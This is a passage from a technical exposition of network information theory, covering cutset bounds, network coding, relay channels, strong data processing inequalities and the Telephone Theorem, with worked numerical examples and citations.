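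Fano's inequality is less informative about a sender that persistently exceeds the limit. If A tried to send an endless file through this network at 3 bits per round, the inequality would show only that the probability of error over long blocks must be at least 1 − 2.5/3, or about 17%. *Strong Converse Theorems for Classes of Multimessage Multicast Networks* (2014) attributes this weakness to a factor of 1/(1 − ε) in the bound, where ε is the probability of error. For certain classes of network, a proof based on Rényi divergence, a generalisation of relative entropy, shows that the probability of error above the limit approaches 1 as blocks get longer, a result known as a strong converse.

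Listing every cut soon becomes impractical, since a network with 30 nodes between the source and the destination has more than a billion. The Ford–Fulkerson algorithm finds the smallest-capacity cut without examining them all. It repeatedly looks for a path with spare capacity from source to destination and sends as much flow as the link with the least spare capacity allows. A new path may run backwards along a link already in use, which reroutes some of the earlier flow. Permuter and colleagues note that the algorithm must finish if all the capacities are whole numbers, because each pass adds at least one unit of flow.

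In the four-node network, it could first send 2 bits per round from A through C to D, which fills the link from C to D. It could then send 0.5 bit through B, which fills the link from B to D. The links from A to B and C still have spare capacity, but B and C can't send any more to D. A and the nodes it can still reach, B and C, form one side of the smallest cut. The total flow is 2.5 bits per round, which equals that cut's capacity.

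### Full cooperation on each side

The cutset bound treats the nodes on each side of a cut as a single machine. In the derivation, the far side combines everything its nodes receive before it reconstructs the messages. The inputs on the near side may have any joint distribution, as if the senders coordinated every transmission. Computation is unlimited on both sides. The bound still holds for nodes that cannot cooperate this well, because nodes that share everything can carry out any scheme available to less cooperative ones.

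This assumption loosens the bound in the four-node network. The bound for the cut around D assumes that B and C have the whole record from the beginning, but they start with none of it. If they can send only what they received in earlier rounds, D receives no information about the record in the first round. It then has at most 7.5 bits after 4 rounds instead of 10, and an error of 1% takes at least 9 rounds instead of 8.

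Cooperation can also raise the permitted rate. Suppose two senders each transmit a binary digit and a receiver gets only the sum, which is 0, 1 or 2. If the senders choose independently and use 0 and 1 equally often, the sum is 1 half the time and has an entropy of 1.5 bits. If they coordinated to make all three sums equally likely, the entropy would be log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. Permuter and Shanin point out that for channels with several senders, the cutset bound has the same form as the true capacity but does not require the senders' inputs to be independent. The bound therefore allows a total of about 1.585 bits per step here, although senders who cannot confer achieve at most 1.5.

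### Replies from the far side

Adding a return link from D to A would leave the limit in the four-node network at 2.5 bits per round, because the link would belong to none of the four cutsets. D's replies could influence what A sends, but the derivation already allows each node's input to depend on everything that node has received so far. Fong and Yeung obtain, as a special case, the classical result that feedback does not increase the capacity of a memoryless channel from one sender to one receiver.

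Replies can still make communication simpler. If a link loses half of all packets at random, a sender who hears which packets arrived can resend each lost one until it arrives, which takes two transmissions per packet on average. Without replies, a suitable code can approach the same rate, but it has to spread the data over long blocks of packets.

When several nodes share a channel, replies can increase the achievable rates. *Lecture Notes on Network Information Theory* (El Gamal and Kim, 2010) shows this for the two senders whose digits add up. Each sender first sends k digits. A sum of 0 or 2 reveals both digits, but about half the sums are 1, and then the receiver cannot tell which sender sent the 1. If the senders also see the sums, each can subtract its own digits to find the other's. Both then know what the receiver is missing and can cooperate to send it at log₂ 3 bits per step. This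 raises the total rate from 1.5 to about 1.52 bits per step, and the best possible scheme reaches about 1.58. That is just below the cutset bound of 1.585, which is calculated as if the senders could coordinate fully from the start. Replies give them part of that coordination.

The gain can be larger with one sender and two receivers. In another example from El Gamal and Kim, the sender transmits three binary digits per step. One reaches both receivers intact. The other two go to one receiver each, and a single coin toss decides whether both digits flip or neither does. Without replies, the two receivers can obtain a total of only 1 bit per step. With replies, the sender learns how the coin landed and uses the shared digit in the next step to tell both receivers. Each receiver can then correct its private digit, for a total of 2 bits per step. The cutset bound allows 2 bits in either case,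 because it lets the receivers pool their outputs.

### Relaying within the same step

The derivation assumes that a node's input depends only on what it received in earlier steps. Some relays can use a signal in the same step it arrives, and for these the classical formula may give a limit that is too low.

Fong and Yeung use a two-node network to demonstrate the problem. Node 1 sends a binary digit to node 2 over a link that flips it with probability ε. Node 2 then sends a digit back, but node 1 receives the xor of that digit and the one node 2 has just received. Node 1 can cancel the digit it sent, which leaves node 2's digit xored with the noise from the outward link. If node 2 must choose its digit before it receives node 1's digit in that step, the return rate is at most 1 − h(ε), or about 0.5 bit per step when ε is 0.11.

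If node 2 instead receives before it sends, it can xor the digit it wants to convey with the digit that has just arrived and transmit the result. The channel applies the same xor again, which cancels the first, so node 1 receives the intended digit without error. The return rate is 1 bit per step even when ε is 0.5, where the classical formula gives 0. Noise-cancelling headphones similarly have to produce the opposing sound while the noise is still present.

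To correct the bound, Fong and Yeung divide each step into stages in the order in which nodes send and receive. The limit is then a sum over the stages. Each term measures the information that the near side's inputs and outputs so far provide about what the far side receives next, for someone who already knows the far side's own inputs and outputs so far. In the two-node example, the classical limit on the return rate, I(X₂; Y₁ | X₁), becomes

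I(X₂, Y₂; Y₁ | X₁),

which can be as high as 1 bit. The order must leave somebody free to go first, because a network in which every node waits for the others would never start.

Fast relays affect the limit in this example because the two directions share noise. *Cut-Set Bounds for Multimessage Multicast Networks with Independent Channels and Zero-Delay Edges* (Fong, 2015) proves that the classical bound still holds for independent channels, at least when every destination must decode all the messages. In the four-node network, the noise on the link from B to D is independent of everything else, so the limit is still 2.5 bits per round even if B and C relay instantly.

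When noises are correlated, the classical bound can be 0 even though information gets through. Fong describes a network with a source, two relays and a destination. The destination receives the xor of five binary digits: one from the source, one from each relay, and two random coin tosses. Each relay observes a different toss. If both relays can transmit what they observe within the same step, they cancel the noise and the destination receives 1 bit per step from the source. If either relay is a step late, no information from the source gets through, and the classical bound of 0 is correct.

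### What breaks the count

An unlisted link invalidates the limit if it crosses the cut. A hidden link that carried 1 bit per round from A to D would add 1 bit to every cut in the four-node network and raise the limit to 3.5. A hidden link from A to B would leave the limit at 2.5, whatever its capacity. Each cut gives a valid bound by itself, so someone who has accounted for everything that enters D can rely on the limit of 2.5 bits per round without knowing how A, B and C are connected. A cut whose links are easy to verify may therefore be a better choice in practice than one that gives a lower number.

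Memory in the channel can also make the count too low. Suppose a link carries one binary digit per step, and a fair coin toss decides for each pair of steps whether both digits flip or neither does. The receiver can always tell whether the two digits sent in a pair were the same, so the link delivers one bit per pair, or half a bit per step. Counting each step separately gives a capacity of 0, because each output on its own is independent of its input. Treating each pair of steps as one use of a larger channel gives the right answer. Limits that depend only on the number of possible messages do not have this problem.

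The calculation also changes if the two sides already share data. For error-free networks with related sources, Thakor, Grant and Chan (2013), in *Cut-Set Bounds on Network Information Flow*, prove that the links across a bottleneck need a total capacity of at least

H(sources on the near side | sources already on the far side).

This can be much less than the entropy of the near side's sources alone. For example, suppose D starts with an old copy of the 20-bit record in which each digit has an independent 11% chance of being wrong. Given that copy, the record's remaining entropy is about 10 bits, so the cutset bound no longer rules out a perfect copy after 4 rounds.

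The links have not become any faster. If X is the record, K is what D knew at the start, and Yⁿ is everything it receives in n rounds, the chain rule gives

I(X; K, Yⁿ) = I(X; K) + I(X; Yⁿ | K) ≤ I(X; K) + 2.5n.

The cutset bound still limits what D gains from the links, but D's total information about the record also includes whatever it had before. A shared random key that is independent of the record leaves this total at 2.5n, because I(X; K) = 0.

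## When the cutset bound is exact and when it is loose

No scheme can exceed the cutset bound, and in some networks no scheme can reach it. How much this matters depends on how the bound is used. Suppose A in the four-node network holds a secret, and D must learn at most 10 bits of it. The bound of 2.5 bits per round guarantees this for 4 rounds. If the true maximum were only 1 bit per round, the guarantee would still hold, but the 4-round limit would be stricter than necessary because 10 rounds would be safe. A backup scheduled at 2.5 bits per round, however, would take two and a half times as long as planned.

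### One source and error-free links

In the four-node network, the limit is exact for a long file, because A can come as close as desired to the flow found earlier if B uses a suitable error-correcting code.

The minimum cut is harder to reach in multicast, where several destinations want the same file. The standard example is the butterfly network, in which every link carries 1 bit per step without error. A source sends digit a to node L and digit b to node R. L passes a to destination 1 and to a middle node, while R passes b to destination 2 and to the middle node. The middle node has a single outgoing link, whose contents reach both destinations.

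Every cut between the source and either destination has a capacity of at least 2 bits per step. But if the middle node forwards a, destination 1 receives a twice and never receives b, and if it forwards b, destination 2 never receives a. Sending a xor b instead lets each destination recover the digit it lacks, as in the earlier exchange through a relay.

For one source and one multicast message, such coding always reaches the smallest of the minimum cuts to the destinations. Avestimehr, Diggavi and Tse (2008), in *Approximate Capacity of Gaussian Relay Networks*, outline an argument from earlier work on error-free networks that helps to explain why. Each node randomly chooses a rule for turning what it receives in a block of T steps into what it sends. A destination confuses two messages only if it receives the same signals under both. When that happens, the nodes that receive different signals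 under the two messages and the nodes that don't, including this destination, form the two sides of a cut.

Every link across the cut must carry the same string under both messages, although the node that sends it received different signals. With a random rule, a link of capacity C bits per step produces such a coincidence with probability 2^(−CT). For all the links in the cutset together, the probability is 2 to the power of −T times the cutset capacity. At a rate of R bits per step there are about 2^(RT) wrong messages, so the probability of confusion is at most

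(number of cuts) × 2^(−T(min-cut − R)).

If R is below the minimum cut, this goes to zero as T grows. The same random rules are used for every destination, so adding destinations only adds terms that also go to zero.

A single source can still fall short of the bound if it has several messages for different groups. Salimi, Liu and Cui (2013) state in *Generalized Cut-Set Bounds for Broadcast Networks* that the standard bounds are exact if each message has only one destination, if there is only one multicast message, or if there are only two destinations. With three destinations, they can be loose even in a small network. Suppose a source sends 1 bit per step to each of two relays. The first relay forwards everything to destinations 1 and 3, and the second forwards everything to destinations 2 and 3. The source has an announcement for destinations 1 and 2 and a private message for destination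 3.

The standard bounds allow 1 bit per step for each message. But at that rate the announcement fills both links, since destinations 1 and 2 each need a full copy, and nothing is left for the private message. The standard calculation adds up the link capacities as if the two links carried independent data. One of Salimi and colleagues' generalized bounds takes account of the duplication. In this network it becomes

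2 × (announcement rate) + (private rate) ≤ 2,

which is exactly what the source can achieve by dividing its time between the messages.

### Several sources

When the bound's assumption of full cooperation is unrealistic only for the senders, a simple fix is to restrict the calculation to the input distributions that the nodes can actually produce (Gohari and Anantharam, 2009, *A Generalized Cut-Set Bound*). If the senders have independent messages, share one receiver and get no feedback, their inputs must be independent, and the restricted bound is exact. In the earlier example of adding two digits, the restriction lowers the bound from 1.585 bits per step to the true value of 1.5.

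Pooling among receivers is harder to correct for. *A Generalized Cut-Set Bound for Deterministic Multi-Flow Networks and its Applications* (Shomorony and Avestimehr, 2014) illustrates the problem with two senders and two receivers. Sender 1 has a message for receiver 1, and sender 2 has a message for receiver 2. At each step, sender 1 transmits one bit, X₁, and sender 2 transmits one bit, X₂. Receiver 1 gets X₁ xor X₂, and receiver 2 gets X₂.

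Anyone who had both outputs could recover both digits, so the cutset bound on the total rate is 2 bits per step. The true maximum is 1 bit. Once receiver 1 has decoded its own message, it can work out every digit that sender 1 transmitted and remove those digits from what it received. That leaves X₂, from which it can decode the other message. Since receiver 1 gets only 1 bit per step, the total rate cannot exceed 1 bit per step. The senders can reach this rate by taking turns.

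The generalized bound uses two sets of nodes, S₁ and S₂, one inside the other:

R₁ + R₂ ≤ I(X(S₁); Y(S₁ᶜ) | X(S₁ᶜ)) + I(X(S₂); Y(S₂ᶜ) | X(S₂ᶜ), Y(S₁ᶜ)).

The larger set, S₁, must contain both senders, and S₂ must contain no receivers. A sender belongs to S₂ exactly when its receiver belongs to S₁. Here, S₁ consists of both senders and receiver 2, and S₂ consists of sender 2 alone. The first term is the information receiver 1's output gives about the two digits, which is at most 1 bit. The second term is the information the outputs add about X₂ when X₁ and X₁ xor X₂ are already known. Those two values determine X₂, so the second term is 0 and the total is at most 1 bit.

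Shomorony and Avestimehr derived this formula by placing two copies of the network in a row, with each receiver in the first copy acting as the corresponding sender in the second. A scheme that works on one copy also works on the chain. The ordinary bound on the chain would still be 2, because it allows the signals in the two copies to be unrelated, while the generalized bound requires them to be the same. The proof covers deterministic networks, in which the inputs determine the outputs.

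The ordinary bound can exceed the true total by any amount. Suppose the example has K pairs, and each receiver gets the xor of its own sender's digit and the digits of all higher-numbered senders. Receiver 1 can decode its own message, remove sender 1's digits, decode the next message from what remains, and continue until it has all K. The true total is therefore still 1 bit per step, but the ordinary bound is K.

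### Functional dependence in the butterfly network

The same problem can occur when links don't interfere. In the butterfly network, let L and R be separate sources with independent messages. Destination 1, which has a side link from L, must now recover only R's message, and destination 2, which has a side link from R, must recover only L's. If every link carries 1 bit per step, the xor scheme still delivers a total of 2 bits per step.

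If the side link from L to destination 1 is removed, the cutset around the two destinations still contains the middle link and the side link from R, so the cutset bound still allows a total of 2 bits per step. But destination 1 now has to decode R's message from the middle link alone. Anyone who reads that link can do the same, calculate what R sends to destination 2, and then decode L's message as destination 2 does. The middle link's one bit per step therefore determines both messages, so the total is at most 1.

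Thakor and colleagues generalize this reasoning in the functional dependence bound. They draw a graph with an arrow from each quantity to everything that a node calculates from it, including one from each decoded message back to the original. To test a set of links, they delete the arrows that leave the set, then repeatedly delete any quantity with no remaining incoming arrows. If nothing is left outside the set, the set determines everything in the network. For independent sources, the capacity of those links must then be at least the total rate of all the messages.

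With mL and mR as the capacities of the side links from L and R, and c as the capacity of the middle link, the bounds on the total rate include:

| Bound | Limit on the total rate |
|---|---|
| Cutset | mL + mR + c |
| Functional dependence | mL + c, and also mR + c |

The functional dependence bound is never looser than the cutset bound. Thakor and colleagues attribute the difference to joint decoding, which the cutset derivation allows. Their method requires each destination to decode its messages using only what it receives itself.

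For error-free links, Shomorony and Avestimehr's chain of copies gives the same answer. Removing the middle link from every copy leaves only the route from R to destination 2. Destination 2 takes the place of L in the next copy, and L then has no route out. Removing one 1-bit link per copy therefore disconnects the chain, so their theorem limits the total rate to 1.

Neither method gives the exact capacity of every network. There is an exact formula for error-free networks with many sources and destinations, but Thakor and colleagues point out that nobody can evaluate it in practice, because it requires knowing every combination of entropies that a set of random quantities can have. A simpler version uses linear programming, but the number of variables grows exponentially with the number of links. The functional dependence bound is somewhat less accurate, but it can be calculated from the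 graph alone.

### The relay channel

A single message with one destination can also fall short of the bound if the links are noisy and a relay takes part. Let X and Xᵣ be what the sender and the relay transmit, and let Y and Yᵣ be what the receiver and the relay receive. El Gamal, Gohari and Nair (2021), in *A Strengthened Cutset Upper Bound on the Capacity of the Relay Channel*, write the cutset bound as

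C ≤ max min{ I(X,Xᵣ; Y), I(X; Y,Yᵣ | Xᵣ) },

where the maximum is over all joint distributions of X and Xᵣ. The first term comes from the cut around the receiver and treats the sender and the relay as a single transmitter. The second comes from the cut around the sender and treats the relay and the receiver as a single listener.

The bound is exact for a degraded relay channel, in which the receiver gets a noisier version of what the relay gets. More precisely, once Xᵣ is known, Y depends on X only through Yᵣ. The receiver's signal then adds no information about X to what the relay's signal provides, so the second term becomes I(X; Yᵣ | Xᵣ).

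Decode-forward reaches both terms. The sender divides its message into blocks, and the relay decodes each block as it arrives, which it can do at any rate below I(X; Yᵣ | Xᵣ). During the next block, the sender and the relay both know the previous one, so they can coordinate their signals to help the receiver decode it at any rate below I(X,Xᵣ; Y). Pooling the relay's and receiver's outputs would not help, because the relay alone can already decode everything.

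If the relay's reception is poor, requiring it to decode the whole message may reduce the communication rate. In compress-forward, the relay instead sends the receiver a compressed description of its noisy signal. The second term of the cutset bound includes that signal, Yᵣ, in full, but the receiver gets all of it only if the relay's link is good enough.

The derivation also discards a quantity along the way. Over n steps, the information that the relay and the receiver together obtain about the transmitted signal is the sum of

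I(Xᵢ; Yᵢ,Yᵣᵢ | Xᵣᵢ) − I(Yⁱ⁻¹,Yᵣⁱ⁻¹; Yᵢ,Yᵣᵢ | Xᵣᵢ).

The standard derivation of the cutset bound drops a nonnegative term that measures how well the earlier outputs predict the current ones when the relay's current input is known. If the current outputs partly repeat earlier ones, the bound counts the repetition as new information.

El Gamal and colleagues keep more of what the standard derivation throws away. One of their limits is

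R ≤ I(X; Y,Yᵣ | Xᵣ) − I(V; Y | Xᵣ,Yᵣ) − I(X; Yᵣ | V,Xᵣ,Y),

where V is an auxiliary quantity that, in the proof, stands for the relay's earlier outputs and the receiver's later ones. The first term is the familiar one, and the other two can only lower it.

El Gamal and colleagues apply this limit to the Gaussian relay channel, a standard model of radio. The relay receives the sender's signal plus noise, and the receiver gets the sum of the sender's and the relay's signals plus noise of its own. Each of the three links (sender to relay, sender to receiver, and relay to receiver) has a gain, which is the strength with which the signal arrives. They prove that the cutset bound is never exact for this channel if all three gains are non-zero.

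The proof is by contradiction. If the cutset bound were exact, both subtracted terms would have to be 0. Then, given the relay's input, V would add no information about X beyond what Yᵣ provides, and Yᵣ would add none beyond what V provides. For this channel, both conditions can hold only if X is independent of Yᵣ given that input. But Yᵣ is a noisy copy of X, so the bound cannot be exact.

The result depends on the two signals adding up at the receiver. Suppose instead that the relay has a separate error-free link to the receiver that carries 0.5 bit per use, and that the sender's signal reaches both of them at the same power as the noise. The formulas of El Gamal and colleagues then give a cutset bound of 0.79 bit per use and a new bound of 0.71. Compress-forward achieves 0.63, so the new bound narrows the range of possible capacities by about half. If the sender's signal reaches the relay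 with at least three times the power of the noise, decode-forward achieves 1 bit per use, which equals the cutset bound.

### How good must the relay's link be?

In 1987, Thomas Cover posed a problem about a relay with a separate, error-free link of capacity C₀ to the receiver. The relay and the receiver observe the sender through independent noise. If C₀ is large enough, the relay can pass on everything it receives, and the capacity from sender to receiver is the largest possible value of I(X; Y₁,Yᵣ), where Y₁ is the receiver's observation and Yᵣ is the relay's. Cover asked for the smallest C₀ for which the capacity reaches this value.

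In one example, both observations are binary digits that noise flips with probability 0.11. The receiver alone can get about 0.5 bit per use, and the two observations together provide about 0.71. The cutset bound is the smaller of 0.5 + C₀ and 0.71, where C₀ is the capacity of the link, so under this bound a link of 0.21 bit per use might be enough to reach 0.71.

El Gamal and colleagues prove that no scheme can reach the full rate with a smaller C₀ than compress-forward needs. In this example, the relay's description has to let the receiver recover every digit the relay received, because each of those digits affects the best guess about what the sender transmitted. The receiver's own digit agrees with the relay's about 80% of the time, which leaves about 0.71 bit of uncertainty about each relay digit. The link therefore needs a capacity of about 0.71 bit per use, more than three times the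 minimum given by the cutset bound. This capacity nearly equals the total rate, but only by coincidence at this noise level.

Cover's original question assumed that the two observations were equally noisy. The theorem does not need this assumption, but it requires the receiver's channel to be "generic", meaning that no input symbol's output distribution is a weighted combination of the others'. El Gamal and colleagues prove it using only standard inequalities for mutual information. Earlier researchers had used geometric methods for the Gaussian and binary symmetric cases, and concurrent work by Liu, which El Gamal and colleagues cite, solves Cover's problem with convex geometry. For some channels, El Gamal and colleagues obtain a tighter bound than their main one by adding an imaginary extra receiver to the analysis.

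### A gap that does not grow with signal strength

The cutset bound is never exact for the Gaussian relay channel, but it cannot be wrong by an arbitrary amount. Avestimehr and colleagues prove this for Gaussian networks with one source, one destination and any number of relays. If C̄ is the cutset bound, the capacity C satisfies

C̄ − κ ≤ C ≤ C̄, with κ = N(2 log₂ η + 3),

where N is the number of nodes and η is the largest number of neighbours that any node has. The gap κ depends on the layout of the network but not on the strength of its signals.

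In the scheme behind the theorem, each relay rounds its received signal to a precision comparable to the noise, maps the result to a random codeword, and transmits it. The relays don't have to decode the message. As in the argument for error-free networks, the destination confuses two messages only if some cut separates the nodes that can distinguish them from the nodes that cannot.

Noise complicates that argument because a message no longer determines exactly what each relay sends. Over T steps, each message leads to at most about 2^(NT) plausible combinations of relay signals, so this ambiguity lowers the rate by no more than 1 bit per node per step. Rounding lowers it further, but neither loss grows with signal strength because the relays discard only detail that is about as fine as the noise.

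For strong signals, this makes the cutset bound a good estimate of capacity. If the layout stays the same and the bound rises from 100 bits per use to 1,000, a 15-bit gap falls from 15% of the bound to 1.5%. For weak signals, the guarantee may be worthless. With one relay, the network has three nodes with two neighbours each, so κ is 15 bits per use. A single link would need a signal about 33,000 times as powerful as the noise to carry that much. Avestimehr and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem matters mainly when capacity is large and that a smaller constant is possible. κ also grows with the number of nodes. For 30 nodes with up to four neighbours each, the gap is guaranteed to be no more than 210 bits per use, which is useful only if the cutset bound is well above that.

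## Strong data processing inequalities: how noise shrinks information at each step

Many chains have no relays that can correct errors, so each step passes on the errors it received and may add its own. The plain data processing inequality guarantees only that information never grows along such a chain. A strong data processing inequality (SDPI) also guarantees a minimum loss at every noisy step.

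### The contraction coefficient

Take a fixed channel with input X and output Y, and let U be any quantity for which U → X → Y is a Markov chain. The contraction coefficient of the channel is

η = sup I(U;Y) / I(U;X).

The supremum, the smallest number that the ratio never exceeds, runs over every possible U and every way X can depend on it. So I(U;Y) ≤ η I(U;X) for every source. Ahlswede and Gács introduced the idea in 1976. Polyanskiy and Wu (2015) show in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* that η also limits relative entropy. If data from two distributions pass through the channel, at most a fraction η of the relative entropy between them survives.

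The erasure channel is the easiest case. It delivers its input X intact with probability 1 − ε and otherwise outputs a blank. The receiver gets either all of X's information about U or none of it, so I(U;Y) = (1 − ε) I(U;X) for every U, and η = 1 − ε.

For the binary symmetric channel, η = (1 − 2δ)². Raginsky's *Strong Data Processing Inequalities and Φ-Sobolev Inequalities for Discrete Channels* (2016) traces this formula to Ahlswede and Gács. Suppose U is a fair binary digit and X agrees with it with probability (1 + r)/2, where r runs from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect copy. The channel's flips reduce r to r(1 − 2δ). When r is small, the mutual information is close to 0.72r² bits, so the channel multiplies it by about (1 − 2δ)². Stronger relationships lose a larger share of their information. At δ = 0.11, η is about 0.608, but the mutual information for a perfect copy drops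 from 1 bit to about 0.5 bits.

### Finding η for other channels

Nobody can search through every possible U to calculate η, but the Dobrushin coefficient gives an upper bound that is easier to find. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. A channel's Dobrushin coefficient is the largest total variation distance between the output distributions for any two inputs. Raginsky credits Cohen and colleagues with proving the bound. For the erasure channel, the coefficient is 1 − ε, which equals η. For the binary symmetric channel, it is |1 − 2δ|, or 0.78 at δ = 0.11, well above the η of 0.608.

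Ordentlich and Polyanskiy (2020), in *Strong Data Processing Constant is Achieved by Binary Inputs*, prove that the coefficient η of any channel equals the largest η among its two-input subchannels, which are the channels that remain when the sender may use only two of the symbols. They take any two input distributions P and Q, fix the ratio P(x)/Q(x) for each symbol x, and vary Q. The relative entropy at the input is then linear in Q, while the relative entropy at the output is convex in Q. A convex function minus a linear one reaches its maximum at an extreme point of the set of allowed Q, and each extreme point here uses at most two symbols.

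Suppose someone holds one of four cards and names, at random, one of the three they do not hold. If the held card is known to be one of two, two of the three possible names are equally likely in either case and don't help tell them apart. The third is the other card of the pair, which reveals the one held. With only two candidates, this is an erasure channel that delivers its input one time in three, so η is 1/3. If all four cards are equally likely, the name gives 0.415 bit about a 2-bit secret, within the limit of 2/3 bit.

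Where even the two-input calculation is awkward, the overlap between output distributions gives a range. Let B be the smallest value of Σ √(P(y|x)P(y|x′)) over all pairs of inputs x and x′. The bounds that Ordentlich and Polyanskiy give then amount to

1 − B ≤ η ≤ 1 − B².

The erasure channel attains the lower bound and the binary symmetric channel attains the upper bound, so neither bound can be improved using B alone.

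### Five links in a row

Suppose a fair random bit passes through five links, each of which flips it with probability 0.11. Every relay forwards each bit as it arrives.

| Links passed | Overall flip probability | Bits that survive | Plain DPI limit | SDPI limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.110 | 0.500 | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.196 | 0.287 | 0.5 | 0.304 |
| 3 | 0.263 | 0.169 | 0.5 | 0.185 |
| 4 | 0.315 | 0.101 | 0.5 | 0.113 |
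| 5 | 0.356 | 0.061 | 0.5 | 0.069 |

The plain limit stays at 0.5 bit, the amount that the first link delivers. The SDPI multiplies this by 0.608 for each of the other four links, which gives 0.5 × 0.608⁴, or about 0.069 bit. The exact value is also easy to find for this chain. Each link multiplies the correlation between the digits by 0.78, so after five links the correlation is 0.78⁵, or 0.289. The overall flip probability is (1 − 0.289)/2 = 0.356, and the exact value is 1 − h(0.356), or 0.061 bit. With the Dobrushin coefficient in place of η, the limit would be 0.185 bit, three times the exact value.

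The remaining gap between 0.069 and 0.061 arises because η is the share of information that the faintest signals keep, and they lose the smallest share. The second link keeps 57% of the information that reaches it, and the fifth keeps 60%. Polyanskiy and Wu also describe a tighter bound, a curve F(t) that gives the most information that can survive when t bits go in. Applying the binary symmetric channel's curve five times, starting with 1 bit, gives exactly 0.061.

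All these limits assume that the relays handle one digit at a time. If a relay can treat n uses of the link as a single large channel, Polyanskiy and Wu show that the coefficient may be as high as 1 − (1 − η)ⁿ, with or without feedback. For ten uses of this link that is 0.9999, so the limit guarantees almost no loss. The actual loss can nearly disappear too. If the sender and each relay transmit every digit 11 times, and the receiver at the end of each link takes a majority vote, a vote is wrong about once in 2,000 digits and about 0.975 bit survives all five links. That is 0.089 bit for each use of a link, more than 0.061, and good codes do far better. For long blocks, the curve version of the limit rises to the link's capacity of 0.5 bit per use, in agreement with the cutset bound.

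An SDPI is therefore most useful when something prevents re-encoding. The relays may lack memory or have no time to wait for a block, or the steps may be physical processes not designed to correct errors.

### From chains to networks

Noisy steps can also form a network with several routes from a source to an observer. Polyanskiy and Wu extend a method that Evans and Schulman developed for circuits with unreliable components. The extension covers any network without directed cycles in which each node's value depends on its parents' values through a noisy channel. Let η_v be the contraction coefficient of the channel into node v, and suppose each node except the source is deleted independently with probability 1 − η_v. For any variable U that affects the network only through the source, the observer receives at most a fraction p of the source's information about U, where p is the probability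 that a path of undeleted nodes connects the source to a node the observer sees.

The proof adds one observed node at a time. Let V be the nodes already counted and W a new one. Given V, the new node can supply at most a fraction η_W of what its parents would add:

I(U;W|V) ≤ η_W I(U;parents of W|V).

Adding I(U;V) to both sides and applying the chain rule gives

I(U;V,W) ≤ (1 − η_W) I(U;V) + η_W I(U;V,parents of W).

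The probability of a connection satisfies the same rule with equality. If W is missing, which happens with probability 1 − η_W, a path has to reach V. If W is present, a path that reaches one of its parents is also enough. Applying the rule one node at a time back to the source therefore gives the limit.

Suppose a source sends a fair binary digit to two relays, A and B. Relay A forwards it to sensor 1, relay B forwards it to sensor 2, and an observer reads both sensors. Each of the four links flips the digit with probability 0.11. The bound treats each link as open with probability 0.608, so each two-link route is open with probability 0.608², or 0.370. At least one route is open with probability 1 − (1 − 0.370)² = 0.603, so the observer can learn at most 0.603 bits about the source digit. The exact figure is 0.472 bits, compared with 0.287 for a single route. Adding the two routes' probabilities,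 as in Evans and Schulman's original estimate, gives a looser limit of 0.740 bits.

If B is removed and relay A feeds both sensors, both routes share the same first link. The limit becomes 0.608 × (1 − 0.392²) = 0.515, and the exact value is 0.374. Adding sensors behind the shared relay cannot raise the limit above 0.608, because the relay's errors reach all of them. Adding fully separate routes can bring the limit as close to 1 as desired.

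The same calculation applies to copying that branches. Suppose each holder of a digit passes noisy copies to two others, who each do the same. Each generation doubles the number of routes and multiplies the probability that a given route is open by η. If 2η is below 1, which for binary flips means an error rate above about 14.6%, the expected number of open routes goes to zero, and even someone who reads every copy in a late generation learns almost nothing about the original. At an error rate of 11%, the upper limit on what that reader can learn levels off at about 0.59 bit.

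### Features that never decay

A step has η = 1 if it copies some feature of its input without error. Suppose a link carries the letters A, B, C and D, but replaces A or B with a random choice between those two, and does the same with C and D. The first link erases which letter of the pair was sent, but the pair can still be identified after any number of links. In general, a channel with finitely many symbols has η = 1 exactly when it has two inputs that can never produce the same output.

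A chain may not take advantage of such a pair. Suppose five letters, A to E, are arranged in a circle, and each link delivers either the letter sent or the next one, with equal probability. A arrives as A or B, while C arrives as C or D, so η is 1. Relays that send only A and C, and correct each letter on arrival, can preserve one bit through any number of links. But if the first letter is equally likely to be any of the five and the relays just forward what they receive, the information about the first letter decays toward zero as the chain gets longer.

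In the second case, which Raginsky studies, the input distribution is fixed, and the coefficient can be lower than η. Ahlswede and Gács found a simple test for when it is below 1. The test uses a diagram with a line between each input in use and each output it can produce. The coefficient is below 1 if the diagram is connected. Otherwise, someone who sees either the input or the output can tell without error which piece of the diagram it belongs to, so the noise does not reduce that information.

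Information can also shrink steadily when η is 1. Polyanskiy and Wu note that for a radio link with Gaussian noise and a limit only on average power, a nonlinear limit on information still applies, but no fixed percentage loss is guaranteed. A sender could save its power for rare, strong pulses that almost always get through.

### The Telephone Theorem

In *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), AI safety researcher John Wentworth asks what information survives an arbitrarily long chain. He compares physical systems to the game in which players whisper a message down a line. Suppose the original message M₀ and the later versions M₁, M₂ and so on form a Markov chain. By the data processing inequality, I(M₀;Mₙ) never increases as n grows. It also cannot fall below zero, so it must approach a limit, and steps far along the chain lose almost no information about M₀.

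The theorem shows that a step loses no information at all about M₀ only if some feature f of Mₙ always equals some feature g of Mₙ₊₁, and this shared value contains everything that either message reveals about M₀. Wentworth calls the equality a deterministic constraint. In the whispering game, message length could be such a feature if every player passed it on correctly.

*Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* states the result for messages with finitely many possible values. By the earlier formula for the exact loss in a Markov chain, I(M₀;Mₙ|Mₙ₊₁) = 0 when a step loses no information. Someone who knows either Mₙ or Mₙ₊₁ then learns nothing more about M₀ from the other. So if a value of Mₙ and a value of Mₙ₊₁ can occur together, they must give the same probabilities for M₀. These probabilities are the shared feature. Conversely, if the two messages always give the same probabilities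 for M₀, they contain the same information about it, so the step loses nothing.

Wentworth's main example is a box of gas left alone. Collisions scramble the positions and velocities of the molecules, but the energy, the number of molecules and the volume stay fixed. He suggests that this is why those quantities summarize a gas well, and that most abstractions people use are summaries of what remains relevant at a distance.

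Wentworth's slogan for the result, that information not perfectly conserved is completely lost, needs qualification, because some information can survive even if no step conserves it exactly. If the first link in a chain flips a digit with probability 0.11 and each later link has half the error rate of the one before, every link loses something, yet about 0.30 bit survives however long the chain is. With a constant error rate, however small, the digit is eventually lost. Wentworth allows for constraints that become exact only in the limit and gives an example with redundant copies. Someone cuts two pieces of string to match an original, then two to match each of those, and so on, with independent errors of standard deviation σ. The error that each generation adds to the average length shrinks so fast that the total variance never exceeds σ². All the later generations together are therefore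 at least as good as one direct measurement of the original.

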